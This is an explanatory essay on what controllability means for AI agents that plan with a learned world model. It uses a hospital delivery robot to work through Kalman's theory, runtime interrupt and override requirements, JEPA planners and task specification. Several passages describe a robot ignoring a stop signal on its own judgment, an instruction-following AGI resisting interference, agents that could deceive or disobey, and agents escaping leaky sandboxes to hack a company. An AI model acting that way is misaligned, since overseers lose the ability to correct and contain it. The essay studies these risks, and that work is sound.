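# What controllability requires of AI agents that plan with a world model

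## What does it mean for a task-completing agent to be controllable?

An agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them to bring about a result. Agents range from very simple ones, such as thermostats, to more capable ones, such as robots that find their own way across a building. Some researchers want to build capable agents around a world model, the part of an agent that predicts how its possible actions would affect its surroundings. A person would give such an agent a task, and the agent would predict the results of different courses of action and carry out one that completes the task within safety limits set by people. The best-known advocate of this design is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, a company that is developing world models. LeCun says that agents of this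 kind can be controllable and safe by design. His critics reply that the design leaves the difficult problems unsolved, including how to state the task and whether the agent will accept correction.

Much of this disagreement comes from different uses of the word "controllable". Control engineers have used it since 1960 for a precise mathematical property. AI safety researchers mean something closer to the everyday sense, that people can direct a machine and stop it. AMI Labs uses the word without defining it.

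### One robot, two routes

Suppose a hospital robot must bring medicine from the pharmacy to a ward within ten minutes. The delivery is its task, meaning a goal that a person gives the agent and that has an end. The robot is finished once a nurse has the medicine, whereas a robot told to keep the patients healthy would never be finished.

To get there, the robot takes actions such as speeding up, braking, turning and calling a lift. Each action changes the state, which is whatever the robot needs to know about the present to predict what comes next. The state includes the robot's position, speed and battery charge, and where people are standing in the corridors. *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (Kalman, 1963) describes the state as the least information about a system's past that is enough to predict the past's effect on the future. If two robots stand in the same spot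 with the same charge and the same people around them, how each got there makes no difference to the prediction.

In a lecture that Brown University reported in *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), LeCun defined a world model as a model that predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an imagined action. By chaining these predictions, a robot can predict what will happen along a whole route before it moves. The planner proposes sequences of actions, uses the world model to predict the result of each, and keeps the sequence that scores best. An agent that chooses its actions this way is a planning agent.

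Say the planner finds two candidate routes. Route A goes through the main corridor and takes 4 minutes, with a 2% chance that the robot bumps into someone. Route B goes round by the service lift and takes 9 minutes, with a 0.1% chance. Over a thousand deliveries, that comes to about twenty collisions on route A and one on route B.

Both routes meet the deadline, so the task alone does not determine which one the robot should take. A planner that ranks faster deliveries higher will pick A. If the hospital adds a safety limit, such as at most a 0.5% chance of a collision for any plan, only B is allowed. If the limit is 0.05%, neither route passes, and the robot should report that it cannot do the job as stated. The task cost is a number that the planner tries to minimise, and it is lower the closer a predicted outcome is to completing the task. In a planning agent, a guardrail is a cost or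 constraint that penalises unsafe predicted states or rules them out. A specification is a statement of the task or the limits that is precise enough to check an outcome against, as "at most 0.5%" is, whereas "drive carefully" is too vague.

Most of the agents now under discussion work differently. They are LLM agents, which use large language models (programs trained on very large amounts of text) to act through software tools such as a web browser. In the Brown lecture, LeCun said that almost none of today's agents can predict the outcome of their actions, and that acting without such predictions might be dangerous. An LLM agent can write out what it expects a command to do before running it, so his claim is easier to defend if it means that the architecture of these agents has no separate component for prediction.

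### The control engineer's definition

In control engineering, the plant is the physical object to be controlled, and its inputs are the quantities engineers can change, such as the positions of a car's accelerator and steering wheel. In *On the General Theory of Control Systems* (1960), Kalman called a state of a plant controllable if some input signal brings the plant from that state to a chosen resting state, zero, in finite time. The plant is completely controllable if every state is controllable. Gilbert (1963) quotes a more familiar definition from Kalman, which requires that some control action can take the system from any initial state to any desired state in finite time. For the continuous-time linear systems described next, this is equivalent to complete controllability.

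In a linear system, the rate of change of the state depends on the state and the input only through multiplication by constants and addition. With *n* state variables collected in a vector *x* and a single input *u*, and in the letters that textbooks now use, the equation is

*dx/dt = Ax + bu*

The matrix *A* describes how the state changes without input, and the vector *b* describes where the input enters. Under Kalman's test, the system is controllable if the vectors *b, Ab, A²b, …, Aⁿ⁻¹b* are linearly independent, meaning none is a linear combination of the others. Equivalently, the matrix with these vectors as columns has rank *n*. The input pushes the state along *b* at first, and the system's own dynamics then spread that push along *Ab*. When the *n* vectors together span the state space, the input can move the system to any state.

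The hospital robot on a straight stretch of corridor passes the controllability test. Its state is (position, speed). The motor changes the speed, so *b* = (0, 1), and the speed changes the position, so *Ab* = (1, 0). These vectors are linearly independent, so the right sequence of motor commands can bring the robot to any point at any speed.

Now suppose the robot carries two identical medicine boxes, and a single dial heats or cools both. Let *x₁* and *x₂* be their temperatures relative to the surrounding air. Left alone, each drifts back towards air temperature at the same rate:

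*dx₁/dt = −x₁ + b₁u*

*dx₂/dt = −x₂ + b₂u*

Here *A* is minus the identity matrix, so *Ab* = −*b*. The two vectors lie on one line, so the rank is 1 instead of the required 2, and the system is not controllable. The terms in *u* cancel in the rate of change of *b₂x₁ − b₁x₂*, leaving minus the combination itself, so the dial cannot affect it. If the dial acts equally on both boxes, this combination is proportional to the difference between their temperatures. Boxes that start equally warm therefore stay equally warm, so a pharmacist cannot use the dial to make one warm and the other cold.

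This hospital example adapts one Kalman gave in 1960. He used it to warn engineers that if they look only at the sum of the two outputs, a common factor cancels in their equations, so the pair looks like one ordinary system and the part that no input can reach is hidden. IEEE's *Controllability* accordingly treats controllability as a precondition for designing a feedback controller.

Kalman's definition is only a precondition, though, because it requires that a suitable input exists but not that anyone can find it. For a linear plant whose *A* and *b* are known, he also gave a feedback rule for computing the input, which brings every state to zero in at most *n* steps. But he noted that only fragmentary results existed at the time for random and nonlinear systems, and that even in the linear case a limit on the strength of the input can put some states out of reach. Later theory covers many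 nonlinear systems, but it still has to start from a model, and no one can write down an exact model of a corridor full of people. A nurse may therefore know that some sequence of commands would get the medicine delivered but have no way to find it.

The definition also concerns only where the system ends up. Route A and route B both take the robot from the pharmacy to the ward, and the rank condition does not distinguish between them.

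For task-completing agents, the biggest gap in Kalman's account is that his plant contains no planner. The engineer sets the input directly, and the plant responds according to physical laws. In the hospital, the planner controls the motor, and the nurse can only give commands to the planner. If the robot's chassis passes the rank test, the planner can drive it anywhere, but whether the nurse can depends on how the planner responds to "stop". A more manoeuvrable body doesn't give her more control, and it makes things worse if the planner doesn't follow her commands.

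### Control while the agent is running

*Position* (Li, Feng and Sun, 2026) defines an AI system as controllable if explicit control signals can reliably interrupt, override, redirect and constrain it at runtime, that is, after training, while it is working. The system must also keep its ordinary usefulness when nobody is sending such signals.

A nurse on the ward interrupts the robot by pressing stop. A supervisor overrides it by rejecting the route it has picked, redirects it by sending it to a different ward, and constrains it by closing a corridor to it for the afternoon. The clause about usefulness matters as much as the rest, because a robot that never left the pharmacy would obey every prohibition but deliver nothing. Li and colleagues wrote the definition for LLM agents, and ControlBench, their set of risky test tasks, covers only those. But the definition doesn't depend on how the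 agent chooses its actions, so it applies to a planning agent without change.

They break the property down into five requirements, which look like this for the robot:

- Authority: the system respects a clear ranking of control signals, and the higher one wins. If the ward asks for speed and the hospital's limit excludes route A, the limit prevails.
- Interruptibility: a stop signal ends the whole course of action, and does so in time. A robot that halts and passes the package to a second robot to finish the run does not meet this.
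- Runtime enforceability: the control binds during operation. Deleting route A from the list of permitted plans counts; training that makes the robot less inclined to choose A does not.
- Persistence: the control stays in force over long jobs and changing circumstances, and under attempts to get round it. A closed corridor is still closed on the robot's fifth trip, and still closed after a visitor tells the robot that it has reopened.
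- Auditability: the system logs the signals, and what it did about them, in a form that people can inspect afterwards.

To meet these requirements, Li and colleagues sketch a software layer between the agent's decisions and the outside world. It would store the ranking of who may command what and translate general policy into conditions a machine can check. For example, "do not endanger patients" might become the 0.5% limit. The layer would also monitor the actions the agent proposes and block, pause or redirect them when necessary. They present it as a design target and don't claim to have built it. For the robot, translating policy looks like the hardest step, because someone has to decide that endangering patients means a collision, and that 0.5% is the right limit, before the layer can enforce the policy.

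Li and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of control has drawbacks. A badly designed layer blocks too much or calls for human attention when none is needed, and it adds new ways for the system to fail. On route B the robot has one minute to spare, so a single unnecessary two-minute halt makes the medicine late. The five requirements also don't determine who holds the authority, to which a nurse, a pharmacist, the hospital's technical staff and the manufacturer all have some claim. Li and colleagues argue that where the stakes are high, losing control may do more harm than occasional interruptions. That seems right for a robot among frail patients, though a hospital would have to judge the stakes for itself.

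### "Controllable and safe" at AMI Labs

AMI Labs lists among its aims AI systems that "are controllable and safe". The one mechanism it mentions is a world model that takes actions into account, which would let an agent predict the consequences of its actions and plan a sequence of them to accomplish a task "subject to safety guardrails".

LeCun (2024) used the phrase before the company existed, in slides for a talk at Harvard that called for systems that are controllable and safe "By design, not by fine-tuning". In a Paris talk, partly transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he added that fine-tuning is what happens with LLMs. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, often on examples of the behaviour its makers want, and produces a tendency to behave that way. A robot fine-tuned on careful driving will usually take route B, whereas a planning agent with a guardrail would compute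 the 2%, compare it with the 0.5% limit and discard route A every time, as long as its predictions are right.

This is a promising answer to the runtime enforceability requirement in Li and colleagues' list, since the limit affects every decision. It also covers the everyday part of control, which is giving the agent a job and boundaries. AMI Labs does not mention stop signals, whose instruction prevails in a conflict, or records that outsiders could inspect. Its public statement is a short description of aims, not a technical specification, so the company may well have plans for all of these. For now, the company uses "controllable" to mean that the agent plans towards a set task within set limits, which is narrower than the runtime definition.

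LeCun's comments on recent accidents show why completing a task and respecting a limit need separate treatment. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, asked him about incidents such as the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He answered that the agents were doing exactly what their operators had asked, and he blamed the sandboxes, the sealed-off computing environments that should have contained them, for being leaky and "horribly designed". If he is right, the agents carried out their tasks, but the limit failed because it existed in the operators' intentions and in a faulty sandbox. By the standard of Li and colleagues, that is a failure of control regardless of who or what is to blame. Planning agents could fail in a similar way, because their guardrails can exclude only what somebody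 has thought to write into them.

### Obedience and good values

Most work on AI safety is called alignment, which Li and colleagues describe as training models to follow human preferences, safety policies and norms. The more ambitious aim is an agent that shares human values. Sharing human values is a different property from controllability, and the robot can have either one without the other.

A robot could meet all five requirements without caring about anything. It would deliver and stop when told, stay out of closed corridors and log everything. If a thief got hold of a supervisor's badge and used it to send the robot to the car park with a load of opioids, the robot would go and log the trip accurately.

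Suppose a robot cares about patients as much as the best nurse on the ward. A doctor sees a blood test, withdraws the prescription, and sends the stop signal. The robot does not know about the blood test. It predicts that the patient will be in pain without the medicine, so it keeps going. It may injure the patient even though nothing is wrong with its values.

One might object that the second robot is simply not aligned well enough. A robot with truly good values would have some modesty about what it does not know, so it would be ready to stop when a doctor says stop. Li and colleagues reply that alignment shapes what a system does by default, while controllability is about whether it remains subject to authority when the default is unsafe or in dispute. The objection is partly right, since a modest robot would accept many stop signals. But it would accept them based on its own estimate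 of who knows better, and the hospital most needs the signal to work when that estimate is wrong.

*Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* argues for making artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broadly human-like abilities across many fields, obedient first. It proposes an agent whose central goal is to do what its human principals tell it, as they meant it, and to check with them before doing anything consequential. The essay compares this agent to a good employee, who does not raise sales of one product by reducing sales of another, because the boss might not want that, and who asks before committing the company to anything large. The claimed advantage is that nobody has to settle ethics or state human values precisely before switching the system on. Following instructions also includes stopping on command. The essay acknowledges that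 power stays with whoever gives the instructions, who may be vicious, and that a system that took instruction-following to an extreme might try to keep those people from interfering with its ability to carry out instructions.

Minai (2025), in *Position Paper*, doubts that agents with general intelligence can be made controllable. He contrasts submissive agents, which have attributes such as obedience, honesty and reliability, with capable agents, which have autonomy, creativity, their own motivation and lifelong learning. He argues that useful agents need the capable agents' attributes, but that these also give them the means to deceive and disobey. He concludes that near-total human control is impossible even in principle, and that the most we can hope for is behaviour that almost everyone finds acceptable almost all the time, as with well-behaved people and trained animals. He applies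 this even to modest jobs, including those of a robot waiter and a nursing-home attendant.

A capable agent could disobey, but that does not show that it will, or that a locked ward door would fail to contain it, so this step of the argument is weak. It is also doubtful that carrying medicine between two points requires creativity or self-generated goals. A task with a clear end may need far fewer of these attributes than the work of Minai's attendant, who has to deal with whatever the residents do. The argument about learning is stronger. An agent that keeps learning for years could lose the good behaviour its makers built in, and a test on the day of delivery would not reveal this. Anyone who wants a controllable planning agent has to keep its abilities narrow or show that its controls will keep working as it learns.

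### What the robot has to get right

For the hospital, a controllable robot has to meet several conditions, and it could meet some of them while failing the rest. It has to understand the task as the nurse meant it, which is to deliver the medicine to a person on the right ward. Leaving the package outside a locked door after nine minutes doesn't count. When nobody intervenes, it has to finish the delivery and then stop, without circling back to make the delivery more certain. It has to stay within its limits even when they are inconvenient, such as by taking route B although route A is faster. It also has to remain open to correction when this interferes with the task. If a nurse halts it for two minutes on route B, it should stop even though it will miss the deadline.

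The hospital must also be able to check all this, and watching the robot work is slow. Even if every trip carries the same independent risk of collision, the hospital needs about 600 collision-free trips to be 95% confident that the risk is below 0.5%. Some facts may not be visible from outside. Kalman proved in 1963 that a linear system's responses to its inputs identify only the part of the system that is both controllable (inputs can reach it) and observable (outputs reveal it). A learned planner is not a linear system, so the theorem does not carry over, but the hospital faces a similar difficulty because a record of safe deliveries contains no information about how the robot would respond to a command it has never been given.

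## How does a planning agent turn a task into actions?

LeCun calls his design for planning agents "objective-driven". An objective is a quantity that the agent tries to minimize or maximize, such as the task cost. The agent works out its actions when it needs them, instead of learning a direct link from each situation to an action. LeCun first described the design in a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. The slides for his Brown lecture, *World Models* (2026), restate the planning part.

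### The parts of the agent

Perception turns readings from cameras and other sensors into an estimate of the current state. Memory adds what the sensors can't show now, such as that one of the lifts broke down this morning. The world model starts its predictions from this estimate.

The cost modules score the predictions. In the 2026 slides, the task cost applies to the last predicted state and the guardrail costs apply to the states leading up to it. The 2022 paper instead divided the costs into an intrinsic cost, which engineers fix in advance, and a critic, which learns to predict future values of the intrinsic cost. The critic still has a role in the slides, where LeCun advises researchers to give up reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, except to adjust the world model or the critic when a plan fails to produce the predicted outcome.

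The actor proposes actions and sends the chosen one to the motors, so the planner is part of this module. In the 2022 paper, the actor can also contain a policy, a network that maps the state directly to an action. The policy learns to imitate the planner's results so the agent can handle familiar situations quickly.

The last module, the configurator, sets up all the others for the task. It would turn "take this to ward 6 by 10:20" into a task cost, and direct perception towards door numbers and people. A person's instruction enters the agent through this module, so much of the control described in section 1 depends on it. It is also the least developed module. The 2022 paper left open how a configurator would learn to break a complex task into subgoals, and in the systems described below people do its work by hand.

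### One planning cycle

Let *s(0)* be the present state, *f* the world model, and *a(1), …, a(H)* a possible sequence of actions. The number *H* is the planning horizon, which is how many steps the agent looks ahead. The world model predicts one state after another:

*s(t) = f(s(t−1), a(t))*, for *t* = 1, …, *H*

The planner looks for the actions that minimise the total cost

*J = T(s(H)) + G(s(1)) + G(s(2)) + … + G(s(H))*

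where *T* is the task cost and *G* the guardrail cost. *G* applies to every predicted state because a collision on the way matters even if the medicine arrives. The agent then carries out only *a(1)*, observes the new state, and solves the whole problem again from there. Engineers call this receding-horizon control or model predictive control. LeCun traces planning with a model back to the optimal control theory of the early 1960s. Engineers of that period wrote down the equations for *f* themselves, whereas the systems below learn *f* from images.

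Suppose the hospital robot is at the pharmacy door. Its task cost is the number of minutes until the nurse has the medicine, or 1,000 if she won't have it within ten minutes. Its state includes a running total of predicted collision risk, and the guardrail cost is 1,000 for any state in which that total is above 0.5%, and 0 otherwise. Route A takes 4 minutes but breaks the limit, so it scores at least 1,004. Route B, by the service lift, takes 9 minutes and stays within the limit, so it scores 9. Staying in the pharmacy scores 1,000. The planner picks route B, and the robot carries out the first action, driving two metres towards the lift.

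The camera now shows a bed blocking part of the service corridor, and the planner starts again from this new state. Driving on at full speed would take the predicted risk over the limit, so that plan scores more than 1,000. Slowing down to pass the bed adds half a minute and brings the total risk to 0.2%, for a score of 9.5, so the robot slows down. If it had carried out its first plan without looking again, it might have hit the bed. No engineer had to write a rule about beds, but the world model has to predict what happens when the robot meets one.

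Many planners use the cross-entropy method, because quantities such as speed and steering angle vary continuously and the planner can't try every sequence of actions. The method draws a batch of random sequences, scores each with the world model, keeps the best few, and draws the next batch from a distribution fitted to those. In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) used batches of 300 sequences, kept the best 30 each time, and ran up to 30 rounds, so the world model scored as many as 9,000 sequences for one plan.

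An agent's success depends on its search method as well as its world model. Maes and colleagues note that the cross-entropy method may settle on a plan that is not the best overall, and that it becomes harder to use as the number of possible actions grows. They also compared search methods using the same world model on Push-T, a simulated task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. The agent succeeded 96% of the time with the cross-entropy method, 84% with Adam and 26% with plain stochastic gradient descent (the last two are standard methods that follow the slope of the cost).

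### Predicting in a latent space

A world model for the hospital could predict the next camera image, but most of the image is irrelevant to the delivery, and some of it is unpredictable. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes et al., 2025) gives the example of a scene with a moving object and a tree. A model can predict the object's path but not the exact position of each leaf, yet if it predicts pixels, it has to use computation on the leaves too.

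LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder, which is a neural network, compresses each image into a list of numbers called the latent state. A second network, the predictor, computes the next latent state from the present one and the action. Training uses recordings of images *o(t)* and actions *a(t)*. In the simplest version, it adjusts the networks to make this error small:

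*‖ predictor(z(t), a(t)) − z(t+1) ‖²*, where *z(t) = encoder(o(t))*

The error can fall to zero if the encoder outputs the same numbers for every image, but the latent state then contains no information. Researchers call this collapse and have several ways to prevent it. Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, took an encoder that other researchers had already trained on images and kept it fixed. Maes and colleagues trained the encoder together with the predictor and added a second term to the error. This term is large unless the latent states spread out in a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, so it penalizes a constant encoder.

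A person gives one of these agents a task by supplying a picture of the finished job. The encoder turns the picture into a latent state, and the task cost is the distance between that state and the predicted final state. For the delivery, the picture might show the nurse holding the package. The agent treats the job as finished when the scene's latent state is close enough to the picture's, which depends on which details the encoder keeps. Maes and colleagues tested three such models on a simulated arm that moves a cube. They could recover the cube's position from the latent states with high accuracy, but they recovered its orientation poorly for all three models. A latent state of this kind might not contain the information a hospital would need for a guardrail that keeps a bottle upright.

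### What researchers have built

Three systems show the progress of this approach. DINO-WM, from 2024, works in simulation. V-JEPA 2-AC is the action-conditioned version of V-JEPA 2, so its predictions depend on the robot's actions. It controls a real robot arm. LeWorldModel is much smaller and was also tested in simulation.

| System | Tasks | Training data | Success rate | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
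| DINO-WM, by Zhou and colleagues | Six simulated tasks, including mazes, pushing a block, and moving rope or loose particles | Recorded runs from each simulator | 90% to 98% on the four tasks with a pass mark | Up to about 50 times as long as LeWorldModel |
| V-JEPA 2-AC, by Assran and colleagues | Reaching, grasping, and picking and placing with a real arm | Over 1 million hours of internet video, then under 62 hours of robot video | Reaching 100%; grasping a cup 65%, a box 25%; picking and placing a cup 80%, a box 65% | 16 seconds per action |
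| LeWorldModel, by Maes and colleagues | Four simulated tasks: two rooms, a two-joint arm, Push-T, and moving a cube | 10,000 to 20,000 recorded episodes per task | 96% on Push-T | Under 1 second per plan |

In all three cases, one world model can serve many goals without separate training for each. Zhou and colleagues' system had a 90% success rate on Push-T, compared with 32% for the best of the other world models they tested. Its success rate fell to 34% on objects with unfamiliar shapes, but this was still higher than the alternatives achieved.

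The robot results are the most relevant to the hospital. Assran and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2-AC in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data, with ten trials per task in each. Octo, a robot model trained to imitate demonstrations, succeeded in only 15% of trials at picking and placing the cup and 10% at picking and placing the box. The individual percentages are rough. Success rates were higher for picking and placing than for grasping alone, even though picking and placing includes grasping. This may be due to the small number of trials or to the extra help the researchers gave with picking and placing.

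The researchers gave the arm considerable help, supplying pictures of it holding the object, of the object near its destination, and of the finished job. They also fixed how many steps the arm would spend on each, 18 in all, and tried camera positions by hand until one worked. At 16 seconds of computing per action, 18 steps take nearly five minutes. A hospital robot in a busy corridor couldn't stand still for 16 seconds before every movement.

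LeWorldModel largely removes the delay, at least in simulation. It has 15 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and trains on a single graphics processor in a few hours. On Push-T it did slightly better than DINO-WM, which scored 92% in the same test, but it did worse on the simplest task, moving between two rooms. The goals were also close. In the test settings that Maes and colleagues describe, the goal was a state that the recording reached 25 time steps later.

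In all three systems the planner minimises only the distance to the goal picture, with no guardrail cost. Assran and colleagues did limit each arm movement to about 13 centimetres, but they did so because larger movements were unlike the training data. These experiments are therefore good evidence that prediction and search can complete short tasks, but they provide almost no evidence about whether guardrails work.

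### Planning over longer periods

A nine-minute delivery is much longer than these tasks. If the robot's motors take ten commands a second, the trip needs 5,400 commands. Even with only two choices for each, the number of possible sequences has more than 1,600 digits. Errors also build up, because each prediction starts from the one before it.

LeCun proposes hierarchical planning. In an example from his slides, someone in an office at New York University wants to get to Paris. The top level plans in large steps and sets getting to the airport as a subgoal. To get there, the level below plans to go down to the street and catch a taxi. The hospital robot's top level might plan a route from the pharmacy to the lift to the ward, while the lowest level plans the next second of driving.

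Researchers have begun to test this idea. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a method that trains a coarse and a fine world model in the same latent space and uses the coarse model's predictions as subgoals for the fine one. The method raised success on long tasks by up to 44 percentage points and needed as little as a third of the planning computation. It worked with several existing world models, including DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2-AC.

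Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026), in *H-JEPA*, a paper from AMI Labs and several universities, gave each level its own latent space. With two levels, the upper planner chooses macro-actions, each of which stands for several ordinary actions. It minimises the distance between its last prediction *y(K)* and the goal:

*‖ y(K) − y(goal) ‖²*

Its first predicted state, *y(1)*, becomes the subgoal. The lower planner chooses ordinary actions so that its own last prediction, *z(h)*, comes close to *y(1)* after an encoder *E* has translated it into the upper level's latent space:

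*‖ E(z(h)) − y(1) ‖²*

The robot carries out the first of these actions, and both levels then plan again.

In a simulated maze with a four-legged robot, planning with three levels raised the success rate from 18% to 73% while using less computing. That was nearly twice the rate of a comparable hierarchy with one shared latent space. Adding a fourth level lowered the rate to 63%. On Push-T, three levels did badly, and Zhang and colleagues think this is probably because the recordings were too short to give the upper levels enough training data. They also applied the method to videos of real robots, but tested the plans against recordings rather than on a robot.

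Their results point to a difficulty for guardrails. In one environment, the agent shared four rooms with a second dot that moved by itself and occasionally jumped to a random place. The dot's position became harder to recover at higher levels, while the agent's own position remained clear. Losing this detail helps long-range planning, since nobody can predict where the dot will be much later. But a person stepping out of a doorway is also fast and hard to predict. An upper level that had dropped such details couldn't check a limit on collisions with people. The lower level would have to check it, but it looks only a short way ahead, so it might detect that a corridor is too crowded only after the upper level has sent the robot there. LeCun's slides place guardrails at every level, but the planning objectives of Zhang and colleagues contain none.

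*FF-JEPA* (2026) describes another way to get subgoals. A network trained on successful demonstrations proposes them, and an ordinary planner works towards each in turn. Nobody has to supply a picture of the finished job, a requirement the paper calls impractical for many real tasks. The disadvantage for control is that the demonstrations now define part of the task. If the people who recorded them took shortcuts, the subgoals may include them, and the nurse who sends the robot out could not easily tell.

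### The claim that planning agents are safe by construction

The argument for safety by construction is that the agent chooses every action through a search, and the guardrails are part of what the search minimises. The agent therefore never acts without first checking the predicted results against its limits. LeCun's 2026 slides leave out his earlier phrase "by design".

LeCun compares LLM agents to System 1, psychologists' term for fast, automatic thinking, because he thinks they don't predict the results of their actions. He compares planning agents to System 2, which is slow, deliberate thinking.

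The advantage in this argument is real. If the hospital lowers its collision limit from 0.5% to 0.3%, the new limit applies to every task from the next plan onward, without retraining.

But the construction guarantees only that the robot follows the lowest-cost plan its planner found, according to its own world model and cost functions. If the world model wrongly predicts an empty corridor, the plan still passes the check. The policy in the 2022 paper leaves another gap, because actions taken directly from it skip the search and therefore the guardrails. "Safe by construction" fairly describes how the limits enter the agent's decisions, but whether the agent behaves safely depends on how good its parts are.

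### World models inside other agents

LeCun's contrast also assumes that an agent without a separate world model cannot predict what its actions will do. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) cast doubt on this in *General agents contain world models*. They proved that an agent that is good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment, whatever its architecture, and that people can recover this model from the agent's choices.

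The theorem applies to a simplified environment. It has a finite number of states and at least two actions, the agent observes the full state, the probabilities never change, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. *P* is the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. A goal is a series of subgoals to reach in order, or a choice between several such series, and its depth *n* is the largest number of subgoals in a series. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − *δ*) times that of the best possible agent. An agent with *δ* = 0.1 thus does at least 90% as well as a perfect one. For any *n* above 1, the agent's choices then determine an estimate *P̂* with

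*|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )*

The estimate gets better as the agent becomes more competent or handles longer goals.

An engineer can extract the robot's model by giving it a series of either-or goals and using its actions to tell which half of each goal it is pursuing. Suppose the lift arrives within a minute of the robot's call 90% of the time. Each goal covers 100 calls: either the lift arrives within a minute at most *r* times, or it does so more than *r* times. If *r* is 50, a competent robot goes for "more than 50", and if *r* is 95, it goes for "at most 95". A perfect robot switches at *r* = 90, so the engineer can infer the probability of 0.9 from the switching point. The robot doesn't have to make the 100 calls, because the engineer only needs to know which action it would choose for each goal. With *n* = 101 and *δ* = 0.1, the formula gives an error of at most about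 0.045.

Richens and colleagues also proved that no such method works for an agent that only pursues immediate results, because such an agent can achieve its goals perfectly even when we cannot learn anything about the probabilities from its choices. They tested the extraction method on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error.

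It is uncertain how far the theorem carries over to LLM agents. It assumes that the agent observes the full state of its environment, but no agent observes the full state of a hospital or the internet. It also assumes that every state can be reached from every other, which excludes permanent changes such as a patient's death, the kind that safety limits most need to prevent. If the theorem did carry over, an LLM agent that reliably completed long and varied tasks would have to contain accurate information about what its actions do, and LeCun's claim that such agents can't imagine the effects of their actions would be hard to maintain. Richens and colleagues say they proved only that this information exists in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it to plan.

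An explicit world model still has advantages over a hidden one. A guardrail needs predictions it can check before the robot moves, and a hidden model doesn't provide them, because engineers have to reconstruct it through thousands of hypothetical bets. The reconstruction is also weakest for rare events. Suppose the true probability of a collision is 0.1%. For the same agent, with *n* = 101 and *δ* = 0.1, the estimate could be off by 0.47 percentage points, nearly five times the true risk. The hospital couldn't use it to tell whether the robot meets a limit of 0.5%. An explicit model may also be wrong about rare collisions, but engineers can test its predictions directly and retrain it.

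They can also compare its predictions with what happens while the agent is running. Maes and colleagues tried this with LeWorldModel by moving objects to random places partway through a recording. The gap between prediction and observation grew sharply in all three environments they tested, while a sudden change in an object's colour had no significant effect. A hospital could have its robot stop whenever this gap becomes large, although by then the unexpected event has already happened.

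## Can a task be specified so that completing it is what the user wanted?

A nurse tells a hospital robot, "Take this to ward 6 by 10:20." The robot's planner can't use that sentence directly, because it needs a way to score predicted outcomes. Researchers give planning agents their tasks as pictures of the result, cost functions, formulas in temporal logic, or ordinary language that a program translates into one of these. Every form leaves out part of what the nurse wants, and a planner that searches hard enough tends to find outcomes that score well but aren't what the nurse wanted.

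### The delivery in four forms

The goal picture from section 2, of a nurse holding the package, is convenient because nobody has to define "nurse" or "holding". But the picture has no deadline and doesn't show whether the right drug is in the box. It also contains irrelevant details. If the nurse is standing in bright sunlight, the latent state may include the sunlight, and a good delivery will then score worse on a cloudy day. The picture also doesn't specify the route. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to bring a book to a sofa while avoiding part of the room. A description of the final state covers where the book ends up but not the area to avoid.

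A cost function can include the deadline, as the one in section 2 did by counting minutes and adding 1,000 for a late delivery. (Reinforcement learning uses a reward, which is the same idea with the sign reversed.) Anything without a term doesn't affect the total, so this robot could tip the box over or block a fire door without penalty. If the hospital adds terms, it must also decide how to weigh them. Suppose it adds 2 points for each patient the robot wakes. A 4-minute route that wakes two patients then scores 8, so the robot picks it over a quiet 9-minute route, although the nurse would surely have preferred to wait.

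Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of penalty in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, using a simulated robot arm that pushes a cube across a grid with a forbidden centre cell. For each predicted violation, one version of their agent received a penalty equivalent to losing half a cell's width of progress towards the goal. That version reached the goal far more often than it obeyed the rules.

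Temporal logic is a notation for requirements about order and time. Its formulas combine statements that are true or false at each moment, using operators such as F ("at some point"), G ("at every point") and U ("until"). With ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", the delivery might be

*F(delivered) ∧ G(¬in_closed_corridor) ∧ (¬outside_pharmacy U label_checked)*

The robot must deliver the medicine at some point, never enter the closed corridor, and stay in the pharmacy until somebody has checked the label. Signal temporal logic adds time limits and measured quantities. An engineer can write *F[0,10](delivered)* for delivery within ten minutes, and *G[0,10](d ≥ 0.5)* for staying at least half a metre from the nearest person during that time. Both formulas are precise, but together they make the delivery impossible, because the nurse has to come closer than half a metre to take the package. The engineer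 should have written *(d ≥ 0.5) U[0,10] handover*, which requires the distance only until the handover.

This form is attractive partly because several parts of a robot can use the same formula. *STeP* (2026) describes a system that places a signal temporal logic formula between a language model's reasoning and the robot's controls. The planner works from the formula, and the system also monitors the formula during execution and sends the results back to the language model.

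A true-or-false formula doesn't help the planner much while every plan it has tried comes out false. For measured quantities, engineers can use the margin instead. A trip whose closest approach to anyone is 0.8 metres satisfies the half-metre rule by 0.3 metres, and one whose closest approach is 0.4 metres misses it by 0.1 metres, so the margin shows which failing plans are close to passing. "Delivered" has no such natural scale. *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (2026) describes a method that replaces the hand-designed margin with a learned prediction. This gives a useful score even for abstract statements like "delivered", but the search then depends on how accurate the prediction is.

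The nurse would find it easiest to specify the task in ordinary language. Quartey's LIMP system uses large pretrained models to turn an instruction into explicit constraints and a map of the things the instruction refers to, both of which people can inspect. That should reveal some misunderstandings, such as the wrong ward. But the nurse's sentence leaves out most of what a human porter would take for granted, like handing the package to a member of staff and keeping it upright. The program has to guess these requirements or omit them. To check its guesses, the nurse would have to read temporal logic or rely on another program to translate the formula back into English.

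### Why a planner exploits mistakes in a learned cost

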